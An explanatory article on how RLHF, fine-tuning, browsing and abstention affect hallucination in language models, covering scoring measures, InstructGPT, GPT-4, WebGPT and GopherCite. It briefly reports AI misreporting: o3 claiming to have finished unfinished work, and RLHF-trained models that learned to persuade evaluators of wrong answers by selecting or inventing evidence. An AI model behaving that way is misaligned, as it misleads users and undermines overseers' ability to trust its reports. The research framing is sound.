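# Reducing hallucination in language models through human feedback, fine-tuning and abstention

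## What hallucination is and how it is counted

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. Its suggestions included "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, whose initials do not match. "I don't know" would have served the user better. Since 2021 developers have tried to make such errors rarer by training models on human and automated judgments of their answers, letting them search for sources, and teaching them to decline when they lack the answer. How well these attempts have worked depends a good deal on what one counts.

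A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents a specific detail, such as a citation, a date, a quotation or a completed action. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles and years, all wrong. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Models that carry out tasks sometimes invent actions too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested GPT-5, its earlier model o3 sometimes reported finishing work that it had not finished.

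Fabricated references can reach a court before anyone checks them. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reported that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had again cited a court case that does not exist. The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but decided it did not affect the outcome. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the reference may have come from an AI-generated search summary.

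### Falsehood and unfaithfulness

Many researchers use the word "hallucination" more broadly. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the text conflicts with knowledge about the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from material the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the news article being summarized said the agency approved it in 2019. A reader can catch this error by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about vaccines.

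An answer can be true but unfaithful to the source document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. An answer can also be faithful but false, as when a model accurately summarises an article that contains a mistake.

Bang and colleagues go further and propose removing truth from the definition, so that a hallucination is output inconsistent with either the model's input or its training data. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris games that answer is wrong, but it agrees with everything the model had access to, so they would not count it as a hallucination. Their argument is partly practical. Judging truth requires an outside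 authority, which people may dispute, and hallucinations and factual errors need different remedies. Abstaining prevents invented content but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying up-to-date documents does.

Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most developers include, and also ask about things that do not exist. Most other tests compare answers with facts about the world, and a user who receives a wrong date is misinformed whatever caused the error. It is therefore clearer to use "hallucination" only for false statements about the world and "unfaithfulness" for departures from a supplied text.

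### How training shapes an answer

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word; it is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Pretraining produces a base model, which writes by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday this way. Kalai and colleagues base a statistical theory of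 hallucination on this difference.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to do so. Trainers, the people developers pay to write, rank or check answers, write examples of good responses, and the developer trains the model further to imitate them. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. But Bang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which introducing new facts through fine-tuning encouraged models to hallucinate. One explanation is that a model which imitates answers containing facts it never learned picks up the habit of supplying such details, whether or not it knows them.

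In preference-based fine-tuning, trainers compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a judge would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the compared pairs. Some developers use another AI model to judge the answers.

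These methods can either reduce or increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues credit them with reducing some kinds, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that trainers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference. Both can be true, because a trainer will probably recognise a popular myth, but an invented date in a well-written paragraph looks just like a real one until somebody checks it.

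Abstention is a response that declines to answer or says the model does not know, such as "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source." Graders usually count a request for missing context as abstention too. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Over-abstention means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. It is harder to observe than an error because someone has to make the model answer anyway. A model can also answer while stating an assumption or mentioning that context is missing, but models seldom do this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), some questions left out who or what they referred to. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions. Only 27 of the attempts stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52.0% of the 471 were wrong.

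A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right and attaches 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested calibration in two ways in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They first asked models to state a percentage with each answer, and found that the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. They then asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. For OpenAI's o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched accuracy, so it indicated reliability better than the stated percentages did.

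Two years later, ordinary wording was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right. *Wrong with Confidence* found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, someone judging by the wording alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

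### Scoring short answers

When asked a factual question with a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions, around these three outcomes. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men but adds that it is unsure about van Dijk, because an answer that contradicts the reference answer is marked incorrect even if it is hedged. A reply telling the user to look it up counts as an abstention. A language model grades each response by comparing it with a reference answer that two trainers had agreed on. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. The questions were hard in 2024, but in September 2025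 OpenAI wrote that some models scored near 100% on them.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models are told beforehand that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The test has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are right but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8.

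Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, and *N* the number of questions. Four measures follow:

- Accuracy = *c* / *N*
- Wrong-answer share = *i* / *N*
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*N* − *c*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the share of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers, in which the model stated something false. The net score ranges from −100 to 100 and counts an abstention as zero.

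Three invented models, each facing 100 questions, show how far the measures can diverge.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 35% | 87.5% | 25 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 10% | 18.2% | 35 |
| C | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% | 90% | 81 |

Model A beats model B on accuracy by 15 points but loses on the other three measures. Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, its model o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

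Suppose A and B are the same model with two different thresholds for answering. A then answers 40 questions on which B abstains, getting 15 right and 25 wrong. B over-abstained on the 15 that A got right. Accuracy rises with the extra answers because it counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention. The net score falls by 10 points because only 37.5% of the extra answers are right.

Whether the attempts were worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k*, an answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average. Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*), called the correctness threshold. The net score sets *k* at 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. With any penalty below 0.6, A would overtake B. Wei and colleagues also discuss a penalty of 9, which puts the threshold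 at 90%. Over the 100 questions, A would then score −255 points, B −45 and C 9. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo observe that no single penalty suits every question, because a mistake about an elevator's capacity is worse than a mistake about "PGGB".

Model C has the highest hallucination rate of the three, although it is wrong on only 9 questions in 100. It failed to answer ten questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to nine of them. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often a user should expect an error. Of the answers that C does give, 91% are right, compared with 82% for B and 63% for A. The rate is also calculated over a different set of questions for each model, and C's ten are presumably the hardest. Real models can show the same effect. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leading model has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies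 about 12 wrong answers in 100 and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

The net score also has a weakness, because it can rank a model highly even if it never answers. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues calculated would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Reporting accuracy alongside the share of wrong answers makes such a model easy to identify, because both would be zero.

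Published figures also need care because developers use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of 75% on SimpleQA, meaning wrong answers divided by all questions. Artificial Analysis's formula gives 99% for the same results. Elsewhere in the card, the phrase means the percentage of individual claims that contain an error. Developers sometimes leave out basic facts about a test. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, gave barely any detail about the company's internal hallucination benchmark and omitted the number of test items.

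### Scoring long answers

None of the four measures works well on a biography or a medical explanation, which may contain dozens of claims, most of them true. If one date is wrong, marking the whole answer right or wrong ignores either the error or all the correct claims. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims would have a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty claims would have a 64% chance.

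Researchers therefore divide the answer into separate factual claims and compute a claim error rate, which is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims. For GPT-5, OpenAI had its model o3 list the relevant claims in each response, then check them in batches of ten with a web browser and mark each one true, false or unsure. The accuracy of the error rate depends on the accuracy of this grader. OpenAI used a similar automated grader on typical ChatGPT conversations, and when it had people verify the claims, they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Still, with that much disagreement, a small difference in error rate is weak evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

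A model can also lower its claim error rate by saying less. If a biography contains 40 claims and 8 are false, its error rate is 20%. If the model drops the 15 least certain claims, 6 of which are false, 25 claims remain with 2 errors, and the rate falls to 8%. Losing nine true claims to remove six false ones may be worthwhile, but it doesn't improve the model's knowledge of the subject. Padding the original biography with 40 trivial true claims would halve the rate to 10% but leave all eight errors in place. Reports should therefore give the number of true claims alongside the claim error rate, much as they should give accuracy alongside the share of wrong answers.

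## Fine-tuning on trainers' preferences, 2021 to 2024

In early 2021 OpenAI gave some customers InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions. In January 2022 it made later versions the default for developers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explained the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Making up facts was one of the faults they wanted to correct in GPT-3, which was a base model. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers had developed for simulated robots and Atari games and then applied to summarizing text. With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the technique to nearly anything a customer might type, and it later fine-tuned GPT-4 the same way.

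### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as trainers after a screening test. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the trainers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers.

Next came the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a trainer ranked between four and nine answers, most of which the supervised model had produced. Four ranked answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. The reward model learned from the pairs by minimizing the average of

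loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the trainer preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a trainer would prefer *y*₁. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so the algorithm makes a larger correction.

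The loss depends only on which answer the trainer chose, so the reward model learns any preference trainers have for fluently written errors. The choices were also noisy. Trainers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of trainers whose rankings were not in their training data.

In the last stage the model answered some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. PPO maximized the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

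*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and β was 0.02. An answer that had become 100 times more probable therefore cost 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what trainers like, and a model that pursues its score too hard can find answers that score well and read badly. Trainers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with one 100 times as strong.

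The penalty keeps the model's behavior close to that of its supervised predecessor, including the faults. If the supervised model already tends to invent dates, the new model incurs no extra penalty for inventing them.

Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on several public tests. To limit the drop, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on next-word prediction with pretraining text during this stage. Their paper uses "InstructGPT" to mean the version with this additional training.

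### Instructions on truthfulness

When trainers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. It reversed that order for the final evaluation, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". They left the mismatch for later work. They reasoned that a model that puts truth first must sometimes refuse requests, and might then refuse harmless ones too.

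The evaluation guidelines defined a truthful answer as one that gives accurate information and does not mislead. A summary should not add details that are missing from the original text. If a question rests on a false premise, the answer should say so instead of calling the matter unclear. Trainers could still rate a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes areas such as medicine and law.

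OpenAI had also asked trainers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, but InstructGPT picked up cautious phrasing without learning when to use it. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that rewarding humility had taught the model to hedge on easy questions like this. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise. It answered that "some experts believe" eating a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state, inventing the experts, and then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers attributed the model's acceptance of false premises to a shortage of training prompts that contained them.

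### Results at each stage

One measure covered tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the text the user supplied. Trainers marked answers that contained information absent from that text. OpenAI calls such additions closed-domain hallucination, which is a form of unfaithfulness. In the paper's headline comparison, trainers marked 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's, which seems to show that human feedback halved the problem.

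Supervised training on the trainers' examples removed most of the unfaithfulness, and the later training on preferences brought some of it back. A chart in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's announcement of January 2022, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. These figures combine three sizes of model, and the one for InstructGPT is a little below the paper's 21%, but both are more than double the supervised model's rate.

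Trainers nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large supervised model 73% of the time, under guidelines that ranked truthfulness above helpfulness. They compared answers to every kind of prompt, and most prompts supplied no source text, so they may have preferred InstructGPT for reasons other than faithfulness to a source. Answer length may also matter, because half of the example answers to trainer-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that imitates such short answers has little room to add unsupported claims.

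The other measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. "I have no comment" counts as a true answer but not an informative one. Ouyang and colleagues showed the models six sample questions and answers before asking the test questions, then repeated the test with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters each.

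| Model | True | True and informative | True, with the instruction | True and informative, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Without the instruction, reinforcement learning helped a great deal. The supervised model gave more true answers than GPT-3, but nearly all the additional ones were uninformative. InstructGPT gave two and a half times as many answers that were both true and informative.

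With the instruction, InstructGPT compares less favorably, giving false answers to 39% of the questions against 15% for the supervised model. If uninformative true answers count as abstentions, the net score is about 6 for the supervised model and −8 for InstructGPT. The version without the extra training on pretraining text scores about 53, so reinforcement learning by itself cannot explain why InstructGPT declined so rarely. The extra training, which protected its other skills, appears to have weakened its response to the instruction.

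Automated graders produced the numbers in the table. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement over GPT-3 as small but significant when people judged the answers, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Still, the last stage of training seems to have made the model better than the supervised model at avoiding common misconceptions, but less faithful to supplied text. Trainers spot familiar myths more easily than invented details, which may explain the difference. Neither measure is a good test of whether a model makes up citations or the birthdays of obscure people.

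Later work on other models has been more pessimistic. Lin, Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fails to make models more accurate and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They traced part of the problem to supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, an effect Gekhman and colleagues also found. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports a further side effect, that a model can remember false answers it produced during fine-tuning. The experiments mostly omitted the drift penalty, and a model that picks its old error from a multiple-choice list will not necessarily repeat it in an open answer.

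### User flags and self-correction in GPT-4

For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI added training data aimed specifically at reducing hallucination. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its attached system card describe two procedures.

To reduce false statements about the world, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual. It then trained the reward model on additional comparisons from trainers. Users ask about their own work, towns and families, so they can notice errors that a contractor would miss. But users flag only the errors they notice, so the most convincing fabrications are the least likely to be flagged. OpenAI later used flagged conversations to test models as well as to train them.

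For unfaithfulness to supplied text, GPT-4 generated the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer, and lists any hallucinations it finds.
3. If it finds some, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the rewritten answer. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

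The reward model's training data then included these pairs as well as the trainers' comparisons. The procedure is inexpensive, and it works because checking an answer against a text is easier than writing a faithful answer in one go. Its weakness is that the same model writes, corrects and approves the answers. If GPT-4 misses an invented detail in both versions, the reward model learns nothing about that detail from the pair.

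GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, which contained questions designed to draw out false answers. The gain was 29 points on avoiding closed-domain hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted the difference between the two gains and thought it fitted their theory, in which arbitrary facts about the world are the hard case.

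The two procedures cannot account for all of these gains, because GPT-4 was also a new and more capable base model. The TruthfulQA results separate the causes somewhat better. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, and the large improvement came after training on human feedback. OpenAI did not check whether that training data contained questions from the test, so some of the improvement could be memorization.

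On multiple-choice exam questions, by contrast, the base model and the finished model did equally well. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how GPT-4 used its knowledge more than how much it had. OpenAI had similarly described InstructGPT's fine-tuning, which used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, this kind of training can stop a model from repeating a myth when it has already learned the truth, but it can't supply a date that the model never learned, so the most the model can honestly do on such questions is abstain.

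### GPT-4's loss of calibration

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable signal of confidence, and training on preferences made GPT-4's signal less reliable. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that answer. OpenAI then grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after fine-tuning, or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

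InstructGPT's training objective shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, that these are their true chances of being right, and that the reward model scores A higher by 0.2. The best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.02, the odds in favor of A grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The model now gives A a probability above 99.99%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Real training stops well short of this limit, and OpenAI published no settings for GPT-4, but the probabilities shift in the same direction. This is because reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the higher-scoring answer, not for reporting how close the choice was.

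Kalai and Vempala read the result as a trade-off that their theory predicts, in which fine-tuning reduces hallucination but raises calibration error. They also point out that the test measured confidence over four printed options, whereas their theory concerns the calibration of free text. The loss of calibration on MMLU therefore does not prove that GPT-4's confidence in a date or a citation became equally unreliable. It is still a bad sign for developers who want a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold, because the threshold works only if confidence reflects how often the model is right.

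### What raters reward

The whole method assumes that people prefer true answers to false ones, at least on average. Three studies tested parts of that assumption.

Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to mark specific errors in model answers, such as factual mistakes, contradictions and refusals, and a different group to rate the overall quality of the same answers. They then estimated how much each kind of error affected the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalize refusals more than wrong answers, which is the opposite of what a developer needs to teach abstention.

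They also had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone, and compared the errors that crowd workers marked with the researchers' own annotations. People preferred the assertive answers and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. The missed errors are the more serious problem for training, because telling trainers to care more about truth does not help them see an error they have missed. The study's evidence that reinforcement learning then makes models more assertive is only preliminary, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge.

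In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models in the standard way on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known answers. Fine-tuning made the models better at winning approval but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers by selecting favorable evidence and sometimes inventing it.

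To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that rewarded the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly and in some cases fell, because the new reward did not encourage persuasive explanations and people often marked the model's answers "unsure". Approval and correctness are thus separate targets, and training moves a model toward whichever one the developer rewards. The time limit made judging answers harder than it would be for a trainer free to research them, but trainers who work through thousands of comparisons are also under time pressure.

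Reward models show the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) added statements of high or low confidence to existing answers and compared the scores. The reward models tended to favor high confidence whether or not the answer was good. A language model trained on such scores can get a higher score by claiming to be sure, which would help explain why models overstate their confidence when asked for a percentage.

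Leng and colleagues tested two fixes. The first added confidence statements to the reward model's training data, so that it learned to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and to low confidence on bad ones. The second left the reward model unchanged and adjusted its score during reinforcement learning by comparing each answer's reward with a running average of past rewards. Stating high confidence then raised the reward for answers above the average and lowered it for answers below. Both methods reduced calibration error, and the models performed about as well as those trained with ordinary PPO, which suggests that this bias can be corrected. However, the correction still relies on the reward model's score to measure quality, so a persuasive falsehood that scores well would be rewarded further for stating high confidence.

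### Helping trainers find errors

These findings may show only that unaided people in a hurry are poor judges, which doesn't mean that human feedback must fail. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained and well-motivated raters, or having several people judge each answer. InstructGPT had room to add judges, since most of its comparisons were each judged by only one contractor to save money.

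More raters help only if they make different mistakes. If each of three trainers independently picks the more accurate answer 70% of the time, a majority vote picks it 78% of the time. But if an assertive tone leads each of them to pick the less accurate answer 60% of the time, a majority vote raises that to 65%. People share a bias toward confidence, so trainers need help seeing the error.

OpenAI developed CriticGPT to find faults in other models' answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it by RLHF to write comments on computer code. On code with errors that models had made naturally, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. It also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that trainers had rated "flawless", so ChatGPT had been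 learning from wrong answers that trainers had approved. Most of these errors were in tasks that did not involve code, which suggests that CriticGPT's skill carried over to other tasks to some extent.

Critics also hallucinate, and CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a trainer to mark down a correct answer. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques but did not test whether a chatbot trained with their help hallucinates less. Code is also easier to check than many subjects, because a reviewer can follow the logic or run the program. To check a made-up citation, a critic has to rely on its own memory, which may contain the same gap.

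By 2025 OpenAI was giving its automated checkers more tools, such as the web browser that o3 used when grading GPT-5's claims. o3 was evaluating a finished model, but developers can also use factual checks during training, in place of a trainer's opinion. In an older approach, the trainer still judges the answers, but the model supplies its sources. OpenAI began testing this in 2021, before it published the InstructGPT paper, by letting a model search the web and quote the pages it relied on.

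## Browsing and citing sources, 2021 to 2026

Browsing means letting the model search for documents and use them while it answers. This can reduce hallucination in two ways. The documents supply facts that the model never learned, including recent ones. They also make answers easier for trainers to check, because a trainer can judge whether a quoted passage supports the answer without having to know or research the subject. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) pursued both aims by fine-tuning GPT-3 to use a search engine and collect quotations.

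### WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues took most of their questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a collection of questions from Reddit users that take about a paragraph to answer. GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the team built a text-based browser. At each step the model receives a written summary containing the question, the part of the page it is viewing and its past actions. This summary is its only record of earlier steps. The model replies with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase or scrolling down.

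One command lets the model quote a passage. If the passage appears on the current page, the browser saves it with the page's title and domain. The model browses until it chooses to stop or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the quotations. It then receives the question and its saved quotations, and writes an answer that cites the quotations by number.

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so trainers demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions with a graphical version of the browser, spending about 15 minutes on each. GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning. Trainers also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, roughly 16,000 of which were used to train a reward model. The browser hid pages from Reddit and Quora to prevent the model from copying existing answers.

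The instructions for comparing answers differed from InstructGPT's. Trainers judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether it was true. In making their final choice, they were to consider unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the question, while OpenAI had told InstructGPT's trainers to put helpfulness first. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make judgments more accurate and more consistent. Yet their trainers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's. Because the tasks were different, this comparison neither supports nor refutes the argument.

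The finished system attempted each question 64 times and returned the answer the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. If a model answers well 30% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one good answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so sampling can help a lot if the reward model can recognize good answers. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model won only 58% of such comparisons, and combining the two methods added little. One likely reason is that repeated attempts can visit many different websites, and the reward model can score the results afterward. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. However, sampling 64 answers requires 64 times as much computation per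 question.

Trainers preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. In another test, new contractors preferred its answers, with the references removed, to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with demonstrators, because facts are hard to judge without references and some Reddit questions get only a few careless replies.

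Nakano and colleagues did not test WebGPT for hallucination directly, because trainers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They inferred that it hallucinated less than GPT-3, based on its factual accuracy, which was about as good as the demonstrators', and on earlier research on retrieving documents. WebGPT's remaining false statements were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

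On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 with either of two prompts. But InstructGPT, which could not browse, scored 71% and 69% on the same measures. The scores are only loosely comparable because the two teams used different prompts and graders, and Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens. Still, a model apparently does not need the web to avoid repeating misconceptions, and browsing should matter more for facts that the model lacks.

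### GopherCite

In March 2022 DeepMind tried a simpler search with a stricter rule about evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built from the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged, shows the model long stretches of the resulting pages, and requires it to support its answer with one exact quotation.

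The model writes its answer, the title of the page and the quotation as a single string. Once it starts the quotation, the software permits only words that continue a passage on the retrieved page, so the model cannot invent a quotation. Nothing restricts the answer itself, which comes first:

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

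The model therefore produces its answer first and then selects a passage to support it. Menick and colleagues point out that their method does not guarantee that the model based its answer on the quotation.

Training went as follows:

1. Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 of these became the first training set. This saved the expense of human demonstrations.
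2. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers taught the model the format. It took only 60 training steps, after which the largest model quoted exactly about 75% of the time even without the software's restriction.
3. Raters saw two answers to a question and marked whether each was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the one they preferred. About 33,000 such comparisons trained a reward model, which, like the raters, saw the quotation but not the rest of the page.
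4. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. The new model's answers then went to the raters and the cycle began again. The team ran it four times for short questions and twice more for longer ones.

The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. The short questions come from the Natural Questions dataset and the explanations from ELI5.

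| Method | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
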